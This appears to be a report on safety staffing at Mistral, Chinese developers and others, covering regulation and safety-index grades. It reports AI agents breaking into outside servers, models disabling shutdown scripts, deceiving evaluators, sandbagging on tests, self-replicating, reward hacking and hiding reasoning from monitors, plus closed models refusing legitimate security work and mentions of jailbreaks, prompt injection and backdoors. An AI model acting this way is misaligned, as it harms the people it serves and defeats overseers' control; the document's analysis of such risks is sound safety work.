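Mistral has a safety team, but there seems to be no public estimate of its size. The company was missing from the September 2025 list of safety organisations and did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 questionnaire. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral hired its 100th employee in September 2024. Two years later, the job board of the investment firm a16z listed it with 1,000 to 5,000 employees, so a safety team of ten would be at most 1% of the staff.

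### The record before and after June 2026

The Future of Life Institute had found no published safety framework from Mistral, and no Mistral papers for its list of safety research, when it stopped collecting evidence for its latest Index on 3 June 2026. Its panel found that only the three large employers had a substantial record of supporting outside safety researchers.

The missing framework is the most informative of these gaps, because a published framework would be easy for outsiders to find.

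Mistral does not appear to have published a safety framework since June. It may have an internal one, because the EU's code of practice asks developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to identify, assess, mitigate and report safety risks (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The company has published a safety paper, however. *Shieldstral*, a technical report from July 2026, describes a small model that filters harmful text and images. Most such filters have a fixed list of forbidden categories, but Shieldstral lets the customer write a rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence. Given the question and the content, the model estimates how likely "yes" is compared with "no" and by default flags anything above 50%.

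To make this work for rules Shieldstral had never seen, Mistral trained it partly on deliberately confusing examples. A language model rewrote a harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a similar one. The new text might describe an assault but not a kidnapping, and Shieldstral had to answer "yes" when asked about assault and "no" when asked about kidnapping. On text tests, Shieldstral matched or beat filters nearly seven times its size.

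Shieldstral is product safety work. Mistral trained it on data from collections on subjects such as toxicity, hate speech and jailbreaks, so the company probably had more ordinary harms in mind than severe misuse. A filter can also protect against severe misuse, as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are meant to, and a customer could write a rule about weapons. The report's eleven core contributors include Lample and Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, so they are not a head count of the safety team.

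### What the safety staff do

Mistral's job advertisement *AI Scientist, Safety* (2024) describes a job attacking the company's models, testing them for bias, building moderation tools and training models to behave safely. The same person would also help write ethics policies and review users' reports of inappropriate content. A larger developer would divide this work into several jobs in different departments, so Mistral probably had very few safety staff in late 2024.

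By March 2026 Mistral had an established safety team and was looking for someone to lead it. *Lead AI Scientist Safety*, its advert for the job, says the leader would manage and coach the team while still contributing technical work. The team's work included training methods that keep models safe in unfamiliar or hostile situations, filters against misuse, automated red teaming and incident reports. It also worked on agents, particularly on *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Candidates needed at least eight years in AI research or engineering, but experience in AI safety was only a bonus.

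The word "safety" in a job title can be misleading. In July 2026, Mistral listed a job on its safety team called *Model Behavior Architect, Safety*, but most of the duties concerned the general quality of the models' reasoning, audio and tool use. An applicant could qualify through expertise in linguistics and translation.

Mistral has also advertised for a security compliance engineer and an offensive security engineer, who would attack systems to look for weaknesses. Its advertisements and publications suggest the following division of work.

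| Kind of work | Evidence at Mistral |
|---|---|
| Product safety | Most of the safety team's listed work, including filters, safety training and incident response |
| Security and policy | Advertised jobs in offensive security and security compliance |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Tests of hacking ability, some with outside partners; no sign of tests for biological or chemical weapons |
| Alignment research | Some overlap through safety training and work on agents; no sign of teams for scalable oversight, interpretability or deceptive models |

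### Testing Mistral Large 4

The hacking tests concern Mistral Large 4, the company's biggest model. Mistral released a preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team a version with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities. This was a sensible precaution because Mistral could still fix or withhold the model before publishing the weights.

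But the model was changing while they tested it. Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets feedback on its attempts at tasks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Testers who finished early would have examined a weaker model than the one Mistral released on 29 October. Without a published framework, outsiders can't tell what test result would have made Mistral miss its deadline.

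On release, Mistral reported that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious hacking requests across three public test collections, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all open-weight models from China. The result is reassuring about people who use the model as Mistral supplies it, but much less so about people who download the weights, since they can train the model to stop refusing.

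Mistral also used dangerous-capability tests as advertising. It announced that the preview could solve 93% of the exercises in Cybench, which xAI's safety framework lists among its tests for risk. Mistral's published account is written mainly for customers who might use the model to find flaws in their own software, but the same score can worry evaluators concerned about what an attacker would do with the model.

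### Control by the customer

This approach follows from Mistral's founding aim of "returning control to users". In its October announcement, it promised customers the power to "own, customize, and control their AI". Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worry most about losing access to a model they depend on. This had happened in June, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks, but nobody can cut off access to weights that a customer already has.

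Mistral also argues that a developer's safety rules can hinder safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the Hugging Face team tried to use Anthropic's models in its response. Nolan reports that the models refused much of the work and the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. Mistral adds that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on a test of reproducing and patching a real software flaw because they refuse the task. Mistral's Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model.

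The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that refusals can hurt defenders in an emergency, but it doesn't show that every user should have a model without refusals. A developer could verify security teams and give them a less restricted version, much as Mistral did for its own testers in October. But the developer would still control access, which Mistral's customers want to avoid.

Shieldstral follows the same principle. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set of categories can be correct, because the same text may be fine for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. This is plainly true of much ordinary moderation, but it is less convincing for help with biological weapons, where a careless customer's rules could endanger people who never agreed to them. Anyone who downloads Large 4 also isn't required to run Shieldstral with it.

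### Mensch's position and the panel's criticism

In September 2026 Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He said companies need systems to contain AI agents, because agents with many tools can do things nobody expects. Mistral gives its business customers systems for monitoring their agents. It has no plans to slow its development of advanced models.

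The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Mistral the lowest overall score of the nine companies it assessed and judged it the most dismissive of frontier AI risk. The panel found that Mistral's leadership consistently played down the risk and had no strategy for alignment or control. It recommended that Mistral publish a framework, engage seriously with the possibility of existential catastrophe, and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks.

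Mensch's later remarks fit most of this criticism, but he did acknowledge some risk from AI systems themselves. An agent that takes unexpected actions is a control problem even if it never threatens humanity. He seems to regard it as an engineering problem that companies can solve with containment and monitoring, and he may be largely right about today's agents. Monitoring works less well against a model that behaves differently when it detects oversight, and Mistral has published no plan for that case.

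His charge of negligence also has some merit. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more safety staff than most developers, yet models from both companies got into other organisations' systems during tests. But the public knows about three of Anthropic's cases because Anthropic described them. Mistral's lack of similar disclosures could mean its agents have behaved better, were less capable of escaping, or were not monitored closely enough.

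Stock also questioned whether businesses could trust Chinese open models, saying that someone could alter a model so that it leaked a company's secrets. Anthropic's auditing experiment with 56 altered models was designed to find this kind of hidden flaw. Mistral's answer is a model with a clear history, trained from scratch on European infrastructure. That helps customers who get the weights directly from Mistral, but a third party could plant the same flaw in a copy of Large 4 and pass it on. Research on detecting such flaws would protect users of both Chinese and European models.

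### Does a developer behind the frontier need less safety research?

One could defend Mistral's small safety effort on the grounds that rivals have better models, though the company's leaders don't seem to make this argument. If stronger models have been in use for months, a weaker one is unlikely to introduce a new kind of danger. Its developer can also use tests and training methods that stronger rivals have published, and leave the study of future systems to the companies that will build them first.

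*Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) described the company in August as still trying to reach the frontier. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 graphics processors at a 10-megawatt site, which Stock called a fraction of what its competitors use. Even after the extra training, the model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench, well below the 60.9% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

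The argument partly holds even for hacking, one of Large 4's strongest subjects. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis supported the company's claims about cybersecurity but found weaknesses in programming. Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. But on Mistral's own chart of Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, it scores 51%, behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. An attacker who can already download either of those models gains little from Large 4, at least by this measure.

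Someone still has to make that comparison for each type of risk, because an average can hide a particular strength. What a model will do for a user matters as much as what it can do. Large 4 beat the leading closed models at reproducing and patching a software flaw partly because those models refused to try. A developer whose models are less capable than the leading ones can therefore still give people more help with dangerous tasks.

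Open weights make this problem worse. Like Meta with Llama, Mistral can't recall or monitor a model after releasing it, so it arguably needs more evaluators before release than a closed developer with an equally capable model. The first open model with a given ability may also create risks that closed models with the same ability did not.

A model can do harm without being among the best. In May 2025, Davies (2025) reported on a study by an American AI security company, which found that two Mistral models gave detailed suggestions for persuading a minor to meet for sex and could suggest ways to make the nerve agent VX break down more slowly. Security companies have a commercial interest in finding such faults, but these are serious, and a developer doesn't need a frontier model to test for them.

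Each developer also has to test its own agents, because an agent that misreads an instruction can delete a company's files whether or not a better agent exists elsewhere. Published methods only partly help, because they may work differently on another model. In Meta's tests, for example, Muse Spark followed hidden instructions far more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

Mistral may not stay behind for long, either. Three weeks of extra training after the Large 4 preview closed about two-fifths of the model's gap with Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. Other abilities may not improve so quickly, and Anthropic's models are improving too. But Mensch describes the American lead as "not extremely large" and expects Mistral's next generation to narrow it "very significantly". If he is right, Mistral should already be hiring people to work on that model's risks, because a new team needs time to build its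 tests before a release.

Being behind is a reasonable excuse for having few people who study systems far beyond today's, but not for having few evaluators or for failing to publish the results that would stop a release.

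## Chinese developers: Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have signed a Chinese industry pledge on AI safety, but none of them had published its own safety framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its AI Safety Index in June 2026. Signatories promise to disclose their safety measures and to decide who is responsible for responding to incidents. In January 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) described Chinese companies' safety promises as becoming more like Western ones, but their public information about safety staff still lags behind. Only Z.ai has given a number, and the most detailed hiring plans come from ByteDance, which the index does not cover.

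### Z.ai

Z.ai's Safety Center has at least ten technical staff, who work on the safety of current products. The company told the Institute that it also has an internal strategy for existential risk from AGI, and that the field was developing rapidly, with many uncertainties remaining about solutions. It has not published the strategy, so outsiders can't assess it. They also don't know who would carry it out, because the Safety Center's listed duties don't include controlling systems more capable than today's.

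In the same survey, Z.ai endorsed two principles that do matter for more advanced systems: that models should reason in a form people can read, and that developers should be careful about penalising bad reasoning during training. A model that loses points for writing "I will cheat on this test" may stop cheating, but it may also learn to cheat without writing it down, so that anyone monitoring its reasoning gets no warning. OpenAI endorsed the second principle too. A small company can follow it with little effort, since it mostly means leaving out a tempting step in training. But checking that the written reasoning still reflects what the model is doing takes research, and Z.ai has no papers on the Institute's list.

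Z.ai has been fairly open to outside checks. In its December 2025 Index, the Future of Life Institute credited the company with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored and being willing to defer to external authorities in an emergency. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that Z.ai was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. A staged release can give testers time with a model before everyone has it, but this helps only if someone is willing to delay the next stage.

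### Alibaba

Alibaba divides safety work between its Qwen model team and its security team. Presumably the Qwen team trains the models to refuse dangerous requests, and the security team protects the services that run on them. Using the security team makes sense, since a large shopping and cloud business already employs people who deal with fraud and intruders. But research on future systems doesn't clearly belong to either team, so each could reasonably leave it to the other.

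The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one of the Qwen team's public products, a family of filters that, like Mistral's Shieldstral, serves product safety. The filters classify prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial in 119 languages and dialects. The controversial category lets a strict service block what a more permissive one allows. One version checks an answer as the model writes it, so a service can stop a dangerous reply before it is finished.

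Alibaba also has four papers on the Institute's list. The Index's panel found that Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' propensity for misalignment, meaning how they tend to behave rather than what they can do. So someone at the company must be measuring this, even if few of the results become research papers.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek has no papers on the list, but it has tested its models for safety. When *Nature* published the company's paper on its R1 reasoning model in September 2025, the supplementary material included a long safety report. It covered public and in-house tests, several languages and resistance to jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 on its own as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with DeepSeek's external filtering system. It also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives,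 and that further training could remove the model's protections.

The filters help people who use DeepSeek's own service. Anyone who downloads R1 has to add their own filters, so the moderate rating is more relevant to them. The report at least shows that DeepSeek had people who could run these tests. The Institute's list was unlikely to include the report because it is attached to a paper about capabilities.

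Some of DeepSeek's engineers may also be doing alignment work that isn't labeled as such. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered how the company reduces reward hacking by its agents. Reward hacking is an old topic in alignment research, but it is also a commercial problem, because customers don't want a coding agent that passes its tests by altering them. An engineer who fixes this is probably on a training team and wouldn't appear in a count of safety staff. The fix may not work on a model that behaves well during training for strategic reasons, which is the problem that most worries researchers who study deceptive models.

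The Institute noted in December 2025 that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that the company had helped set standards for them. This suggests some concern inside the company but gives little indication of how many people have time to act on it.

### ByteDance and Moonshot

In October 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced that its AI research unit, Seed, had set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. According to ifeng's *国内首家，字节Seed设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026), Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. Seed's Responsible AI team and some members of its Chat team moved into the new department.

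AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed was also recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Their work would include safety training at different stages of a model's development, automated searches for vulnerabilities, and tools to monitor and explain what models do. Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models. OpenAI's experience with Superalignment is a reason to wait and see whether ByteDance keeps this promise, particularly as "comparable" is harder to check than the 20% of computing power OpenAI promised that team.

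The department's remit is much closer than Z.ai's to those of the three large employers. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* lists agent safety, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and work on model specifications. ByteDance also plans to work with outside evaluators. The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, called Seed the first frontier lab in China with a separate safety and alignment department. That claim is probably fair if it refers to alignment as well as product safety, although Z.ai already had a Safety Center.

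Seed gave a commercial reason for the investment, saying that safety and alignment would determine whether it could deploy models at scale. The timing suggests that incidents abroad also played some part. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unexpected behaviour by its agents, and Anthropic had since disclosed that its agents had tried to get into US government websites without being instructed to.

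ByteDance has another department with "safety" in its name, but most of its work is not safety research. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that grew out of a global data team and finds, generates, cleans and evaluates data for the company's models. Counting all of its staff as safety researchers would greatly overstate the total. Any count limited to the Index's nine companies would miss the old Responsible AI team and so be an undercount.

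Much less is public about safety staff at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Concordia AI reported in late October that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for cyberattacks. In Mistral's tests that month, Kimi K3 refused far more malicious hacking requests than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so Chinese developers differ in how much effort they put into preventing such misuse, or at least in how well that effort works.

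### What Chinese rules require staff to do

Chinese companies need people working on the kind of safety that regulators assess before they can offer a chatbot to the public. Interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, spells out what the assessment involves. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued it and works under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Labelling rules followed in September 2025.

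| Requirement | Work it creates |
|---|---|
| Keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks | Writing the questions and keeping them current |
| Give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 | Judging answers and retraining the model |
| Refuse at least 95% of questions that the model should not answer, and no more than 5% of those it should | Building filters and adjusting refusals |
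| Monitor the live service with staff in proportion to its size | Moderation |
| Label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data | Product engineering |

The monitoring requirement is unusual because it directly concerns the number of employees. A service with many users needs more monitors than one with few, regardless of how capable their models are. No requirement in the table depends on whether the company is training a model that might deceive it.

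Safety teams anywhere would recognize many of the 31 risks, such as discrimination, privacy violations and the theft of trade secrets. But the first group concerns "core socialist values", and begins with inciting people to overthrow the state. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* says that a substantial part of the regulator's tests concerns conformity with the Communist Party's definitions of safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

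Work on political content therefore inflates any count of safety staff that relies on the companies' own definition of safety. An employee who teaches a model to avoid forbidden subjects is protecting the company's licence to operate and restricting what its users can learn. Much the same training and filters can stop a model from discussing a nerve agent, so a company that has built them for the regulator can extend them to weapons fairly easily. Extending them to scheming is harder, because a filter has to recognise bad outputs and a scheming model would produce outputs that look acceptable.

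China has been slow to issue binding AI rules since 2023. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the regulator has not rushed to issue new hard law on AI and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates to a voluntary framework. The binding rules that do appear tend to address visible harm to users. For example, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers final rules on AI companions, which will give companies more product-safety work.

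### Loss of control in the national frameworks

TC260's voluntary framework covers what the binding rules leave out. In version 2.0, from September 2025, TC260 called for strictly preventing any loss of control that could "threaten the survival and development of humanity", and for keeping AI under human control at all times. It also warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the warning significant but the remedy unsatisfying, because TC260 proposed only to strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread from such models.

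The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, is more specific. It lists "behaviour deviating from expectations" among the risks that come from models themselves. TC260 says that to finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems. The preface adds that AI may be starting to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control.

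Researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI would recognise every item on this list, and several closely resemble what those companies' models did in 2026. It is hard to argue, then, that Chinese developers have few alignment researchers because nobody in authority in China has heard of the problem. But TC260 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority", and the document is guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told state television in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is not compulsory but gives regulators a yardstick for assessing companies.

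To meet the framework described in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a company would have to build safety into every stage of a system's life, from design to retirement. It would assess itself, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. These checks could eventually create many evaluation jobs. An official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre admitted that regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak guardrails was still missing.

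Loss of control may not be a high priority for the Chinese state either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. CAICT acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. The Institute's review of Chinese regulation found no binding rule or voluntary technical standard that applied to existential safety, so a compliance manager choosing what to staff first would probably not prioritise it either.

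That may change as officials pay more attention to AI agents. TC260 made agent safety one of its six standardisation priorities for 2026, and a 90-page report from the standards system proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the report concerns data leaks, misuse of tools and failures that spread between agents, but it also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

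### Research outside the companies

Chinese universities and state-backed institutes publish much more research on frontier safety than the companies do. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months, or almost 90 in total, and identified 11 research groups that had written a substantial portion of them. The Institute's list has 40 papers from all nine developers for all of 2024. Concordia AI probably used a broader definition, so the two totals don't show which country does more, but they make it implausible that Chinese researchers were ignoring the subject.

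The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done some of the safety work that Western companies do in-house. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested recent models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. For each danger, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. None crossed it for cyberattacks, but by the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies' servers.

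In *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University gave 32 AI systems the tools to act on a computer and tested whether each could start a separate, working copy of itself. Eleven succeeded, including one built on a 14-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a personal computer. A system can copy itself on a machine it already controls much more easily than it can spread across the internet against resistance, so the result is an early warning at most. The study is the type of dangerous-capability evaluation that a preparedness team would do.

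The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) works partly on misuse. In a 2025 paper, its researchers described PandaGuard, a testing system they built and used to try 19 jailbreaking methods and 12 defences on 49 language models. No defence was best on every measure, because the stronger ones tended to cost more or make the model less useful. A developer with ten safety staff could use these results to choose a defence without repeating the experiment.

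CAICT tests Chinese companies' models directly. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates part of a CAICT report with July 2025 results for 15 models in the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families. CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a later version of CAICT's benchmark added deception and loss of control. CAICT invites companies to register for its 2026 assessments, so a developer can get an outside opinion without employing its own evaluators.

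China also has a body to represent this work abroad, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. In Chinese it is called a research network, which fits because China's expertise is spread over many institutions.

### Neglect or a different division of labour

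The Index's panel took the harsher view of the companies. In identically worded recommendations, the Institute told Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The panel included Yi Zeng, the founding dean of Beijing-AISI, so it had knowledge of Chinese research. The Institute keeps individual panellists' grades confidential, and his own view may differ from the panel's.

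"Complete passivity" is too strong a description of everything these companies do. DeepSeek tested R1 and published the results, Alibaba measures its models' misbehaviour, and the panel itself credited Z.ai with some proactive research built into its products. The Institute's list omits most of this. Language is probably a smaller problem than it seems, since Chinese machine-learning researchers mostly publish in English. The list leaves out more by counting only companies, because universities and state-backed laboratories do so much of the work in China.

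The phrase fits loss of control better than political content. Companies can defer to the government on political content because it has given them detailed instructions, including the number of test questions. On loss of control, the state has issued a voluntary framework that makes companies primarily responsible for safety. If companies wait for the government to direct them, neither side is obliged to do the work.

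Outside researchers can fill part of this gap, especially because so many of China's best models are open-weight. Relying on them is quite reasonable for interpretability and many dangerous-capability evaluations. It works less well for training, where a developer might need to notice that a particular reward is teaching a model to hide its reasoning. Concordia AI, which monitors frontier models, found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. That pattern could easily arise in a country where companies build filters and outsiders study deception, though the finding is not specific to staffing.

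ByteDance's new department is also evidence against relying too heavily on outsiders. The company could have spent less by continuing to use only universities and evaluators, but it chose to hire its own researchers as well and give them access to its training. Other Chinese developers may follow, especially if customers turn out to accept or reject agents based on safety. For now, CAICT can rate a model high risk and Fudan can show that a model can copy itself, but neither has a say in how the developer trains its next model.

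## Why staffing differs, and whether it shows in the models

The companies with the most safety staff also have some of the strongest models, and their founders worried about AI risk early. Nine companies are too few to separate these two possible causes statistically, but individual cases can rule out the simplest version of each explanation.

### Founders, rivals and open weights

Founders' motives explain staffing well at Anthropic but poorly at xAI. Anthropic began as a safety research lab, so it had reasons to hire alignment researchers before it had a product to protect. Musk has warned about AI for years and personally supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Yet xAI reported only three safety engineers in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's panel found the company largely silent on most policy questions. Musk's distrust of separate safety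 departments probably affected hiring more than his fear of AI did.

The views of current leaders may matter as much as those of founders. The panel noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after the company reshuffled its leadership. Meta set up its present safety team at the time of the reshuffle. But the reshuffle also created a new research division, so Meta might have hired more safety staff even if its leaders' views had stayed the same.

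Companies at the frontier have new risks to study, so companies behind it may employ fewer people to study them. Mistral fits this explanation, but xAI doesn't, because its Grok 4 was among the strongest models in the world in July 2025, when the company had three safety engineers.

Leading companies are also under pressure to move quickly. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which they can justify only by continuing to improve their models. They also have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. These companies can afford many safety researchers but may give them little time with each model.

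Mistral explained its failing grade by telling Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It argued that businesses using its models can build in the controls they need, and that the alternative is "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

If customers do part of the safety work, Mistral needs fewer people for it. But open release can also create work, as when OpenAI did extra dangerous-capability testing on gpt-oss because outsiders could alter the model. Open weights don't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework, since Meta published its first one in February 2025, when it was still releasing the weights of its Llama models.

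### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. The chairs who led that chapter's drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

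The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, sets no minimum number of safety staff. Signatories promise to give the people responsible for managing risk "appropriate" resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, but their promises about testing are more specific.

| What signatories promise | Effect on staffing |
|---|---|
| Evaluation teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing | The company needs access to specialists in fields such as biology |
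| Evaluators have suitable backgrounds, such as a PhD, a recognised evaluation method to their name or three years of relevant work | Beginners cannot run the tests alone |
| Evaluators have enough time, usually at least 20 working days, as well as enough staff and computing power | The company can't leave testing until the week before a release |
| Qualified outsiders also test the model, with some exceptions | Employees have to find the outsiders, brief them and arrange access |

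Signatories have to consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A single team that spent 20 working days on each in turn would need 16 weeks per model, slightly longer than the average gap between the OpenAI launch reports that David Robinson worked on. A company may reuse earlier assessments that still apply, but a team of two or three would have little time for anything else.

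The chapter also requires signatories to define responsibilities for supervising this work. They can do this partly by assigning an executive who doesn't run research or products to monitor how the company manages risk. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese took charge of both research and safety in July 2026. This doesn't necessarily break the code, because OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to somebody else or met the duty in another way.

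A company behind the frontier can avoid outside testing if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, a "safe reference model". But the company must know the reference model in detail, including how it works and what safeguards it has, so Mistral couldn't claim the exemption just by pointing to a more capable closed model from Anthropic.

#### Who signed

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meta are not on the list. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that Meta had declined to sign. Companies outside the code still have duties under the Act and must demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

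Signing is a poor guide to how many safety staff a company has. Mistral signed every chapter and came last in the Index. In July 2025, when its safety team was tiny, xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign, but later published a safety report of more than 150 pages.

Legal duties explain Z.ai's Safety Center better, because Chinese rules require a lot of product-safety work, which is what the center does. California's SB 53 lets each company decide how many people to employ. xAI updated its framework two days before that law took effect, which suggests that the law influenced the document, but there is no sign that it produced a larger team.

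European law may have more effect now that the Commission can enforce it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

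The regulator is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the safety chapter had supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. With so few staff, the office will probably notice a missing document before it notices that a developer's evaluation team is too small to do its job.

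None of these laws can explain why the three large employers began hiring, because all three had substantial safety teams before the duties applied.

### Employers with colleagues in the field

Researchers often prefer to work where colleagues can check their experiments and suggest better ones. Jan Leike and John Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Tomek Korbak moved in the other direction. An interpretability specialist who joined Mistral might have no colleague in the same field. Early hiring therefore gives a company a lasting advantage, because each researcher makes the next easier to recruit.

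The UK government's AI Security Institute shows that a new employer can overcome this. It started in 2023 with no established team, but by September 2025 it had more technical safety staff than any of the three companies, according to one outside list. It hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs of the EU chapter credit its growth to a headhunting team that travelled to California, much higher pay than usual for government and a faster recruitment process. Mistral or xAI could try the same approach, although some of the institute's recruits may have wanted to work for a government and would have turned down another AI company.

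Meta tried hiring a group of colleagues from Virtue AI, but it has said too little about why the arrangement ended for outsiders to tell whether such hiring can work.

The most plausible explanation is that leaders at three companies decided early to pay for safety research, and the people they hired attracted others. Law and open release seem to affect the kind of safety work a company does more than whether it employs researchers to study future systems.

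### The July 2026 grades

In the July 2026 Index, the three companies with the most safety staff received the three highest scores. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The overall score is the average of six subject grades, two of which are in the table.

| Company | Overall score | Existential Safety | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | C |
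| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

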